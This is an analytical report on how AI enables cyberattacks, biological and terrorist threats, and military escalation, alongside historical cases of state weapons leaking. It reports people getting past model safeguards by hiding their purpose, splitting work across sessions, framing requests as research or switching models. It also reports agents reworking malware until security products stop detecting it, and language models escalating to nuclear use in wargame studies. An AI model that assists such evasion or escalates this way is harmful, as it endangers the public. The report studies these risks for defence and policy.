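A success rate of three in ten matters more when attempts are easy to repeat. If each run is independent, five runs give an 83 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). The test network had no defenders to respond to a failed run, but on a real network the first failure might alert someone who then blocks the next four runs.

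### Criminals and lone hackers

By 2026, less skilled attackers were using methods similar to GTG-1002's. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. None of the cyberattackers it describes used Mythos or Fable, Anthropic's most capable model families, so the cases show what people could do with models below the frontier.

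Several cases involve suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victim pays. One operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and automatically searched them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another affiliate broke into a software provider and used that access to take data from about 200 of its customers. The affiliate then collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 companies' systems in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. In a third case, the attackers went from one stolen developer token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

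Criminals searched for exposed keys and extorted companies long before they had AI. AI seems to let a small crew handle a wider range of systems. Anthropic found that the operators often did not understand the networks they had entered. They gave Claude a general goal, such as finding customer data, and let it work out the details.

In spring 2026, a single French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computers for political reasons) used stolen access to Claude to carry out a campaign that would once have suggested a team. The targets were European political parties, media organisations and think tanks. With Claude's help, the attacker developed a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a program that runs many websites, and used it to take over at least four sites. The attacker stole about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a platform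 for managing political campaigns.

AI also helps attackers evade detection. A Russian-speaking espionage operator, whom Anthropic linked to a known Russian state group, had AI agents check whether security products recognised its malicious software. When one did, the agents altered the software and tested it again until it went undetected. Defenders have traditionally slowed attackers down by identifying a tool and blocking it everywhere, which forced the attacker to replace it. Attackers who can automate the rebuilding now need much less effort to do so.

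Individual cases do not show how common such uses are, especially since Anthropic chose these for being notable. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Anthropic researchers Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed and the actual or possible impact. The share of accounts with a medium or higher score rose from about 33 percent in the first half of that period to 56 percent in the second.

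Most of these users (69 percent) used Claude to prepare by developing tools, mostly malicious software. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one machine to another inside a network they had entered. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Users' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). GTG-1002 received the maximum score of 100, although it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk users. Guru and colleagues attribute its higher score to the way it linked those techniques into one largely automatic operation.

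The rising share and the cases together fit the view that AI lets one person attempt more attacks and lets a wider range of people attempt them. The share does not measure damage, however, because the score rates how worrying a case is, including harm that never occurred. The researchers also acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase, and they studied only accounts about which they had enough detail. The severity of attacks has changed less, and the worst documented results are large data thefts and extortion, which criminals could already manage without AI.

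### Biology: the trial with novices

A biological attack also requires skill in handling living material, which people don't gain just by reading the right instructions. A randomised trial in the summer of 2025 tested how much AI helped 153 people with little laboratory experience carry out tasks modelled on the production of a virus. One group could consult AI models, while the other had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group.

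The percentages correspond to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the trial would probably have missed even a doubling of the success rate. It does rule out an effect large enough to turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers. But Bostrom's arithmetic is about small probabilities, and a trial of this size provides little evidence about whether AI raises a chance of 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 5,000.

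### Stronger models and trained scientists

The participants used models from mid-2025. Anthropic tested its models from that year, including Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found them well below the point at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that it can no longer give that assurance for its newer models. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its report on pre-release testing published that June, the company stated that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It nonetheless judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

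Earlier studies also seem to disagree. As Kempkey and colleagues note, a 2024 RAND study found that AI brought no statistically significant improvement in planning a biological attack. In December 2025, another RAND study found that current models could guide users through technical processes needed to develop biological weapons. The two studies used different methods and measured different outcomes.

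Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who received the help and what the researchers measured. A novice may get a correct answer and still ruin the experiment, whereas a trained scientist with a laboratory, staff and money can use the same answer at once. A model could therefore give considerable help to a state laboratory and almost none to a beginner. Developers' tests often score written answers or plans, which a model can get right without any laboratory work. The models differ too. Anthropic's warning about Mythos 5 applies to a version without safeguards, which is relevant if someone steals the weights but is not available to ordinary customers.

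Five biology cases in Anthropic's September account support this reading. All involved practising scientists outside the regions where the company offers its models. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and each project could have had a medical purpose. In one case, a researcher planned work on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The company's automatic filters blocked such requests on its stronger models, so the researcher used weaker ones. Anthropic judged that the weaker models gave mainly clerical help. In another case, a customer of an unauthorised reseller used Claude Opus 5 to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was for research on the virus family that includes smallpox, and the filters let the work through because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

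A third case shows the limits of one company's caution. When Claude refused to answer questions from a platform for life scientists, the platform sent them to a competitor's model. The platform's operator regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

These cases suggest that the largest gains go first to people who already have training and equipment, many of them in state-supported institutions, but the cases cannot show how much closer anyone came to a weapon. Governments are also the easiest actors to deter with threats of retaliation. The danger from terrorists depends more on whether later models can make up for missing laboratory skill. Models have improved since the 2025 trial, but nobody appears to have published a similar one with models from 2026, so the most relevant measurement is missing.

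### How terrorist groups have used AI

Propaganda is the terrorist use of AI with the longest record. The Islamic State's video series News Harvest uses AI-generated presenters to report on the group's operations, according to ADF Magazine, a US military publication on African security. The group also issued a guide to using generative AI securely in 2023, and a media group associated with al-Qaida announced an AI workshop in February 2024. Rita Katz of the SITE Intelligence Group, which monitors extremist media, wrote that one person could now make in hours what had taken teams of writers, translators and editors weeks or months.

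In *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, Neves (2026) lists translation, propaganda, misinformation and attack planning among extremists' growing uses of AI. He considers cybercriminals much more sophisticated, but thinks the boundary between the two groups is eroding. If he is right, the intrusions described above may give some idea of what extremists will attempt later.

Attackers have also used AI to prepare for violence. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) documents several cases, including the bombing of a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, the truck attack in New Orleans and the bombing of a clinic in Palm Springs. It found little evidence that AI improved the outcomes for the attackers. The number of such cases would also rise if plotters had simply begun to use chatbots, like everyone else. To show that AI led to more attempts, researchers would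 need to find an increase in the total number of plots, or plots by people who could not have made them without it.

*Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026; reprinted in part by Homeland Security News Wire) draws on interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, the jihadist group in north-east Nigeria. They said the group had used leading AI systems since 2023 to operate captured weapons, make bombs more lethal, develop tactics, study failed attacks and improve its secrecy. "Trial and error can kill you," a former commander said. "AI gives you accuracy." Former members also said that AI played an important part in learning to turn drones into weapons.

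These interviews are the strongest evidence so far that a terrorist organisation has made AI part of its daily operations. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) calls Juelich's underlying report one of the first detailed field studies of its kind. But former members may misremember or exaggerate, and it is impossible to tell from their accounts how many attacks would have failed without AI. A commander's belief that AI works better than trial and error is weaker evidence than a comparison of attacks before and after the group adopted it.

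Anthropic could directly see the work of a group in northern Yemen that used Claude Code in place of human software engineers to write guidance software for a rocket. The group used separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and review the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many requests but not all, partly because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a guided rocket and returned to Claude within hours to find out why the test had apparently failed. Juelich attributes the project to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, whereas Anthropic gives only the location.

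The Yemeni group already had rockets, engineers and a place to fire them, but it lacked programming skill. A group that is competent in most of what an attack requires may still fail because it lacks one specialist, and even a narrow tool can then make a large difference. The contrast between novices and experts misses this form of uplift.

### What models will agree to do

Tests suggest that safeguards reduce this help unevenly. Tech Against Terrorism, which works to disrupt terrorist activity online, tested 27 models with requests for help with terrorism. About a third of the 2,339 answers gave "meaningful uplift" beyond an ordinary web search, according to The Media Line's *Saudi Arabia Warns AI Is Becoming a Counterterrorism Threat*. The models refused fully in 57 percent of cases. In another 15 percent, they opened with a refusal but then supplied material.

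When the testers described the same technical question as research, the share of answers that complied rose from 17 to 42 percent. Two open-weight models with their safety training removed complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reported in October 2026 that three in five models had failed the organisation's test.

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the best-known American services, had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks when its investigators prompted them, according to Juelich. Such tests show that a determined user can get a plan but not that the user could carry it out, so they bear on the knowledge barrier but not the practical ones.

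### Faster, or different in kind

Many specialists think that terrorists have so far used AI to do familiar things faster. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, said in 2025 that they were using it to accelerate existing activities "rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", according to ADF Magazine. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington research institute CSIS, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It also observes that terrorist groups are usually short of money and prefer cheap, reliable methods such as guns, home-made bombs and vehicles, according to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*.

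David Wells reached a similar conclusion in September 2025 after reviewing public cases. Kempkey and colleagues report that he found none in which AI appeared to provide a capability that would have been difficult to get by other means. The rocket project in Yemen and the interviews with former Boko Haram members, which became public later, make that conclusion harder to maintain in full. Hadley himself identified significant gaps in AI safety that terrorists could exploit, writing in the July 2026 issue of the counterterrorism magazine CTC Sentinel, according to WaterISAC's *CTC Sentinel* (2026).

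Acceleration can raise expected harm without any new kind of weapon or attack. An armed group that learns from each failure in days instead of months will attempt more attacks and succeed more often. Specialists who call the effect cumulative may therefore agree with Juelich about most of the facts. They disagree more about whether such gains will eventually allow attacks that were previously impossible for these groups.

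Past cases are weak evidence about that possibility, because a rare catastrophe will usually be missing from a short record. Suppose models have been capable enough to matter for three years. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack were 10 percent, three years would still pass without one about 73 percent of the time. Even if the yearly chance were 63 percent, as in the more alarming version of Bostrom's calculation, there would be a 5 percent chance of three years without one. Models have also improved so much that little can be inferred from the first of those years about the next.

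The absence of a catastrophe is not evidence that one is coming, but the more alarming view makes a prediction that investigators can check. If each willing actor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, there should be hundreds of failures for every success, and some of the people who failed would have bought suspicious materials, injured themselves or confided in someone. A clear rise in failed attempts at mass destruction would be an early warning, while a continued shortage of them would be evidence against the larger estimates. The test is least reliable for a person who plans alone with a downloaded model, because no AI company sees the questions and the police may learn of the attempt only when the person tries to obtain materials.

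## How state uses of AI can arm others

The rocket builders in Yemen and the ShinyHunters affiliates used a commercial AI service. Hostile actors can also acquire weapons and skills from governments that never meant to help them. This happens in four main ways:

- Someone steals or leaks a tool that the state was keeping secret.
- The state gives or sells a capability to an ally, an armed group or a customer, and the recipient loses it or passes it on.
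- The state uses the capability in war, where others can capture it, copy it or watch how it works.
- The state encourages companies to publish a technology because it expects to gain influence when people abroad adopt it.

Most of the evidence comes from older weapons and hacking tools, so its value depends on how closely AI resembles them.

### EternalBlue

The US National Security Agency (NSA) breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence. When it finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer, who will repair it, or keep the flaw secret and use it. The NSA kept secret a flaw in the part of Microsoft's Windows that lets computers on a network share files, and built an exploit (a program that uses a flaw to get into a computer) called EternalBlue. An attacker could use EternalBlue to break in by sending the target specially formed messages, without anyone opening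 an attachment or clicking on a link.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained EternalBlue and other NSA tools. The agency told Microsoft, but not the public, about the leak, according to International Business Times' *Did the NSA know it was hacked?* Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue in April.

On 12 May, attackers launched WannaCry, a program that locked people out of their files and demanded a ransom in Bitcoin. Because it used EternalBlue, each infected computer could infect others without human help. Microsoft's *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* reports that the outbreak began in the United Kingdom and Spain. It reached at least 150 countries, according to Fortune (2017). Estimates of the damage exceed $8 billion. In December the US government blamed North Korea. If it was right, a hostile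 government used an American tool in a worldwide attack about a month after the tool was published.

NotPetya followed in June. It spread using EternalBlue and a second NSA exploit, EternalRomance, and infected tens of thousands of systems, according to The Hacker News. A third outbreak, Bad Rabbit, also used EternalRomance later that year. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, over NotPetya and other attacks. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* puts the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion.

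Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused governments of stockpiling software flaws that they could not keep safe. He compared the leak to thieves stealing Tomahawk missiles from the US military. Fortune reported that Tom Bossert, the White House's homeland security adviser, replied that the United States was "extremely careful" with such flaws, probably more so than any other country. According to Fortune, officials also said the government disclosed most of the flaws it found, and in November of that year the White House published its rules for deciding which to disclose. But disclosing most flaws does not resolve Smith's complaint, because a single undisclosed flaw was enough for WannaCry.

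The NSA's silence was only part of the cause of the damage. Microsoft's patch had been available for two months, and many of the organisations affected had not installed it or were running older versions of Windows. Millions of systems were still vulnerable at the end of 2018. If the NSA had reported the flaw when it found it, users would have had longer to install the patch, and the agency would have had no working exploit to lose. But it would also have given up whatever intelligence it gathered with EternalBlue, and outsiders cannot judge the value of that intelligence because it remains secret.

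### The trade in exploits

State-grade exploits are still reaching criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance software company was using it against selected targets. By summer, a suspected Russian espionage group had placed it on hacked Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on fake financial websites and used it to steal cryptocurrency from anyone who visited with a vulnerable phone.

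Google's analysts do not know how the Coruna iPhone exploit kit changed hands, but suspect an active market in second-hand exploits. VPNCentral's *Coruna iPhone exploit kit tied to Russian spies* cites a TechCrunch report that researchers trace the kit to Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Google has not confirmed that origin. Google Threat Intelligence Group has since found several separate attackers using a second set of iPhone exploits, DarkSword, in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine.

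A court has established how the tools leaked in one case. Peter Williams, a manager at an American defence contractor, stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker whose advertised customers include the Russian government. His employer had meant to sell them only to the United States and selected allies. His contracts with the broker also provided for follow-on support. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. A US attorney said the tools would have given Russia access to millions of devices, a claim about their capabilities rather than their actual use.

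### Stinger missiles in Afghanistan

In the 1980s the United States gave Afghan rebels Stingers, shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles, to use against Soviet aircraft. Pakistan's intelligence service distributed them. According to Slate, it kept some and sold one to China, which took it apart and developed its own version. Iran's Revolutionary Guards ambushed a rebel convoy, seized several dozen missiles and mounted them on patrol boats.

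American officials knew about the missiles in Iran by March 1988. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported that they had begun asking the rebels to account for each missile before giving them another. These checks did little about the missiles already in Afghanistan, and hundreds were still unaccounted for after the rebels took power and began to fight one another.

The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Bidding to Regain Missiles Sent to Afghans* (1993) reported that the CIA had asked for $55 million that year to buy back the Stinger missiles, more than five times the previous allocation. Other buyers were outbidding its agents, and the black-market price had passed $100,000 a missile. At that price, $55 million would buy at most 550. Years later, with coalition forces in Afghanistan, the United States was still buying. Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, reported that buyers had recovered 26 Stingers and that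 200 were still missing. The price had risen to $120,000, from $65,000 in the early 1990s.

The lasting harm may have been modest. Jim O'Halloran, who edited a reference work on air defence, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that any Stingers left from the 1980s were probably too old to be reliable. But an article in Small Wars Journal argues that the missile, though effective against aircraft, had little or no influence on the Soviet decision to withdraw. If so, the United States paid to supply the weapons and then to recover them, and gained less than is commonly believed.

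### Mexican cartels and drones

Wars also spread skills. Ukrainian and Russian forces have shown anyone with an internet connection how to turn a cheap commercial drone into a weapon. In Mexico, the defence ministry counted 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023, according to CSIS's *Illicit Innovation*. Better reporting may explain part of the rise, but the Jalisco New Generation Cartel now has a unit of drone operators with its own insignia. Most of its drones hover and drop grenades or home-made bombs. In April 2025, a video appeared to show a failed cartel attack, the first with a first-person-view drone, which a pilot steers into the target through a camera.

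Mexican cartels had armed drones before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Mexican police seized one as early as October 2017, and the large increase in attacks also began before the invasion. In 2025, journalists reported that Ukrainian investigators were looking into cartel members who had allegedly joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly drones. Kempkey and colleagues point out that the counted attacks came before those reports, so the alleged training cannot explain them. They also stress that what has spread so far is human skill, not AI. Writers for War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, agree that cartels learn from Ukraine but regard Latin American criminals as innovators in their own right.

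Drones still kill far fewer people in Mexico than guns do. Their main effect has been to spread fear. In 2023, some 600 people reportedly fled one town in the state of Guerrero amid constant attacks.

A government can speed up such learning by sending people as well as equipment. Experienced operators can teach skills that are hard to write down, such as how to fly through jamming or adapt when the enemy changes tactics. Ukraine reportedly sent about 150 first-person-view drones and some 20 experienced operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that overthrew the Syrian government in December 2024. Kempkey and colleagues note that the same reports described this help as modest, because the group had been making its own drones since 2019.

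Governments also learn from each other's weapons. The United States captured an Iranian Shahed attack drone and built its own version, LUCAS. The owner of a weapon has little control over who recovers its wreckage from a battlefield, so Iran could do the same with American drones and pass the improvements to armed groups it supports.

### Cronin's account of what spreads

In *Power to the People* (2020), the security scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin distinguishes between closed and open technological revolutions. In a closed one, such as the development of nuclear weapons, governments and elites control access. In an open one, the public can buy a technology, change it and put it to new uses. According to Cronin, violent groups tend to adopt technologies that are cheap, simple, effective, and easy to buy, carry and hide. They are also more likely to adopt a technology if it has many uses, combines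 well with other new inventions, lends itself to unexpected uses and has symbolic appeal. Such technologies are usually not cutting-edge, she adds.

One of her two main cases is dynamite, which Alfred Nobel patented in 1867 for mining and construction. By 1934 attackers had used it in 52 countries, and attacks became more common as the price fell. The other case, the Kalashnikov rifle, began as a Soviet military secret. The Soviet government later supplied it to allies and armed movements in exchange for influence. Because the rifle was cheap, durable and easy to use, it became the favourite weapon of insurgents far beyond Soviet control.

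Reviewers have questioned how much the theory explains. Luigi Lonardo thought Cronin left the link between access to a technology and an increase in violence largely implicit. Deborah Avant objected that Cronin treats states as guardians of order and overlooks the harm they do with the same technologies. She also warned that the features that attract terrorists to a tool often make it useful to everyone else, so restricting it could have serious drawbacks.

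Cronin's criteria fit older, freely available AI models better than frontier ones. A small open-weight model is cheap, easy to hide and useful for many things, and a group can try it out without risk. A secret state system meets few of the criteria until someone copies it and makes it simpler to use, as happened with EternalBlue.

### Where AI resembles these cases, and where it differs

A stolen AI system would be software, like EternalBlue. Its weights could be copied at almost no cost and serve any number of users, whereas a Stinger can be fired only once. A buy-back would therefore be pointless, because the seller could keep a copy. The weights also would not age as a missile's parts do, although better defences may make the model less useful.

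EternalBlue, the exploit the NSA lost, depended on a flaw that Microsoft could repair with one update. If the NSA instead lost an AI model that was good at finding flaws, the thief could use it to find new ones after manufacturers had repaired the old ones. Defenders' best answer would be to run a similar model themselves to find and repair the flaws first. Organisations that were slow to install updates would again be the most exposed.

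EternalBlue ran on an ordinary computer, whereas a small group would have to rent or hijack the computing power to run a stolen frontier model. Computing power is a much smaller obstacle for military systems that do one narrow job. Russia's Lancet drones carry a small Nvidia computer that recognises targets during the final approach, according to Kempkey and colleagues. Anyone who captures such a drone intact has the program and the hardware to run it, though encryption may prevent them from accessing the program.

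Such capabilities are most likely to spread from Ukraine. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. By 2025, Ukrainian units were also using software that let one operator choose a target while a group of drones coordinated the strike among themselves. Iran learns from how its drone designs perform in Ukraine and applies those lessons to systems it later supplies to the Houthis and to Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group.

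Despite this activity, Kempkey and colleagues reported no confirmed transfer of AI capabilities along these routes as of August 2026, and they treat such transfers as a projection. Their review concentrates on war zones. The lack of public cases is weaker evidence against leaks from intelligence agencies, which may keep a loss quiet, as the NSA did in 2017.

Two cases come close to showing that a state's use of AI has armed others. In 2026 criminals used methods similar to those of GTG-1002, the Chinese state-sponsored group. They may have learned from published accounts of its campaign, but anyone familiar with AI programming tools could have had the same idea. The second case is Coruna, a sophisticated exploit kit. Google's analysts noticed that some comments in the criminals' part of the code read as though a language model had written them. If they are right, AI helped the criminals adapt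 the kit. Coruna was not an AI system, but readily available AI help with programming could shorten the time between the theft of a state's tool and its wider use.

### Open release as a state policy

Governments can also spread AI deliberately. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House described open-weight models as having geostrategic value because they could become global standards in business and research. A government that takes this view hopes foreign companies and universities will build on its country's models rather than a rival's. The Soviet Union had similar hopes for the Kalashnikov, but it could choose who received the first shipments. An open-weight model is also available to people the government would never knowingly supply, though it adds little to what they can do if an equally capable one is already free to download.

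In this invented example, a government decides whether to encourage or restrict the open release of a capable model without knowing whether hostile actors will misuse it on a small or a large scale. The numbers stand for the total value of each outcome to the country.

| | Misuse stays small | Misuse is large |
|---|---|---|
| **Open release** | 10 | −30 |
| **Restriction** | 6 | −5 |

A government's regret is the gap between the payoff of its choice and the payoff of the choice that would have been best. If misuse stays small, releasing the model is better, and restricting it has a regret of 10 − 6 = 4. If misuse is large, restricting the model is better, and releasing it has a regret of −5 − (−30) = 25. One decision rule, minimax regret, selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, which here is restriction because 4 is less than 25.

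Expected value takes probabilities into account. If q is the probability of large misuse, release is worth 10(1 − q) − 30q = 10 − 40q on average, and restriction is worth 6(1 − q) − 5q = 6 − 11q. Restriction is better when

6 − 11q > 10 − 40q, or q > 4/29, which is about 14 percent.

The two rules give different answers whenever q is lower than that. At 5 percent, release has an expected value of 8 and restriction 5.45, yet minimax regret still selects restriction, and would even at one in a million. This is a serious weakness when a government has good evidence that large misuse is unlikely. The rule is more appealing when nobody can defend any particular probability, as is often the case with a new technology.

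Adding an option that minimax regret rejects can also change which of the other options it recommends. Suppose an adviser proposes a reckless third option worth 40 if misuse stays small and −60 if it is large. The best result with small misuse is now 40, so the largest regret rises to 30 for release and 34 for restriction. The reckless option's largest regret is 55. The rule now recommends release, although the payoffs of release and restriction have not changed. Expected value does not have this problem, but it needs a believable estimate of q.

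The answer also depends on whose losses the government counts. WannaCry did much of its damage outside the United States. If two-thirds of the harm from a release fell on other countries and the government ignored that share, the −30 in the table would become −10. With the other figures unchanged, restriction would then have the higher expected value only if the probability of large misuse were above about 44 percent (4/9). A government that considers only its own interests may therefore accept risks that would be too high if harm to all countries were counted.

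Even a large regret does not prove a decision was bad. Suppose officials had sound reasons to put q at 5 percent and chose release, and large misuse followed. Their regret is 25, but release had the higher expected value given what they knew. They should expect one in twenty such decisions to turn out this way. If five in twenty did, they had probably been underestimating the risk. Likewise, a government that releases a dangerous model and escapes harm may only have been lucky.

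A fair judgement therefore has to start from what officials knew at the time and what they did when they learned more. By 1988 the American officials who supplied the Stingers knew that some had reached Iran, so any missiles they handed over without safeguards after that are harder to defend than the first shipments. The NSA's decision to keep EternalBlue is harder to judge because the value of the intelligence it produced is still secret. At least some of those who knew the tool understood the danger. One former employee told The Washington Post that if a target had discovered the exploit and turned it on the United States, the whole Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

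## Military uses that states may fail to control

A government can regret a military use of AI even if nobody steals or imitates it. A system entrusted with a decision may make a mistake, or automated forces may act before the government's leaders understand the situation. Between nuclear powers, either failure could do more harm than any terrorist attack so far.

### The pressure to delegate

Commanders who need hours to choose a target are at a disadvantage against an enemy who needs minutes. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how this can become a feedback loop. AI speeds up combat until people can't take in information quickly enough, so militaries hand more decisions to AI, which speeds up combat again. Each government might prefer that both sides decide more slowly, but still delegate because it expects its rival to. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019),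 a state that fears losing a conventional war quickly may turn to nuclear weapons sooner.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told the US-funded broadcaster VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to act faster than their adversaries. The United States already gains speed from its Maven Smart System, which combines image recognition with other data to identify targets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven in an American corps matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, Maven reportedly gave US commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days to get.

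The evidence on frontier models is less specific. Kahn and colleagues do not identify a frontier model in Maven's reported work against Iran, and software that recognises vehicles in images is very different from a model that recommends a strategy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) says that the US government already uses language models for scenario planning and to suggest courses of action, but it describes no operation in which such advice changed a decision.

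People dispute how much humans decided even when a system's use is well established. Israel used a system called Lavender in Gaza to search databases of suspected combatants. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) presents it as a case of automated execution after humans had set the acceptable thresholds. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels human commanders accepted. On either account, commanders made a crucial decision in advance when they set the confidence level the system had to reach.

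### Approving what nobody can check

Having a person approve each strike prevents mistakes only if that person can spot them:

wrong strikes = recommendations × error rate × share of errors that reviewers miss.

An AI system that proposes targets more accurately than human staff can still lead to more mistaken strikes, even if a human approves every target. Suppose the staff proposes 100 targets, 10 percent of them wrong, and reviewers miss one error in ten. They approve one mistaken strike. An AI system then proposes 1,000 targets in the same time, only 5 percent of them wrong, but the hurried reviewers miss half the errors. They approve 25 mistaken strikes.

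Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. Kahn and colleagues tested for it in 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and in 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had a few seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, and could change their answer. They were told that the advice came from either an AI or a human analyst. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9 percent of trials.

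Cadets were less prone to this error. They changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, and gave more weight to advice that the researchers described as well tested. Training may explain the difference, though the cadets also knew more about AI, and the public had taken the test three years earlier. An officer can check a wing against a drawing in seconds but cannot retrace a recommendation based on thousands of sensor readings. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied, so making a system more reliable can make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

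### Machines responding to machines

When both sides automate their responses, each system reacts to the other's actions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* compares this with the stock-market flash crash of 2010 and describes a hypothetical feedback loop of the same kind with missiles. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns that if several countries retaliate automatically, a false alarm could lead to full-scale war before humans intervene.

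Both sides may fail to see this escalation coming. Suppose A's system answers any attack with 0.9 times the force it received, and B's answers with 1.3 times. A's engineers might reasonably call their system restrained, but each full exchange multiplies the force by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17, so after ten exchanges it is almost five times as great. If each response takes a minute, that happens in 20 minutes. A cannot discover the problem by testing its own system, because the outcome depends equally on B's, which B keeps secret.

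People can break such a loop if they have time. According to Kempkey and colleagues, the superpowers kept the Cold War's smaller wars from becoming a war between them partly because leaders had hours to decide. In their model, the risk that a smaller war grows into a great-power war is proportional to the share of escalations that nobody stops. If shorter decision times raised that share from 5 to 10 percent, the risk would double.

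### Language models as leaders in simulated crises

Researchers have had language models play national leaders to see how they behave under pressure. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes 150 games played by five models that are now old. In each game, copies of one model led eight invented countries for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation later. In the games that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 chose nuclear attacks about 0.2 percent of the time, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7 percent of the time.

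In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. They played 21 games between two nuclear powers, with 329 turns in total. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games, and 76 percent of games reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, however badly it was losing.

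All-out nuclear war occurred three times in the simulated games. Gemini chose it once. The other two cases came from a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to represent accidents and unauthorised acts. GPT-5.2 had ordered a limited nuclear campaign in one game and a final warning in the other, and the rule turned both into all-out war. Each nuclear-level action carried a 5 to 15 percent chance of such an accident. At 10 percent, a leader who takes ten such actions has a 65 percent chance of at least one accidental escalation.

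GPT-5.2 also used tactical nuclear weapons far more often under time pressure, in all of its games with a deadline compared with 17 percent of those without one. A defence ministry that tested it only without deadlines would have thought it cautious.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, seem to find the opposite. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.2, 151 scenarios in many variations and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though the models chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent.

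Part of the gap comes from what the researchers counted. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it (1 − 0.98³¹). Much of the rest probably comes from Payne's rules, which gave territory to whichever side escalated more and ended the game when one side had gained enough, so a model playing to win had good reason to escalate.

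The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and the five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The answers also depended on the country the model was advising, with the average share of nuclear options at 31 percent for North Korea and 10 percent for the United States. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave models an identical crisis in different languages, and some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when reasoning in Japanese than in English.

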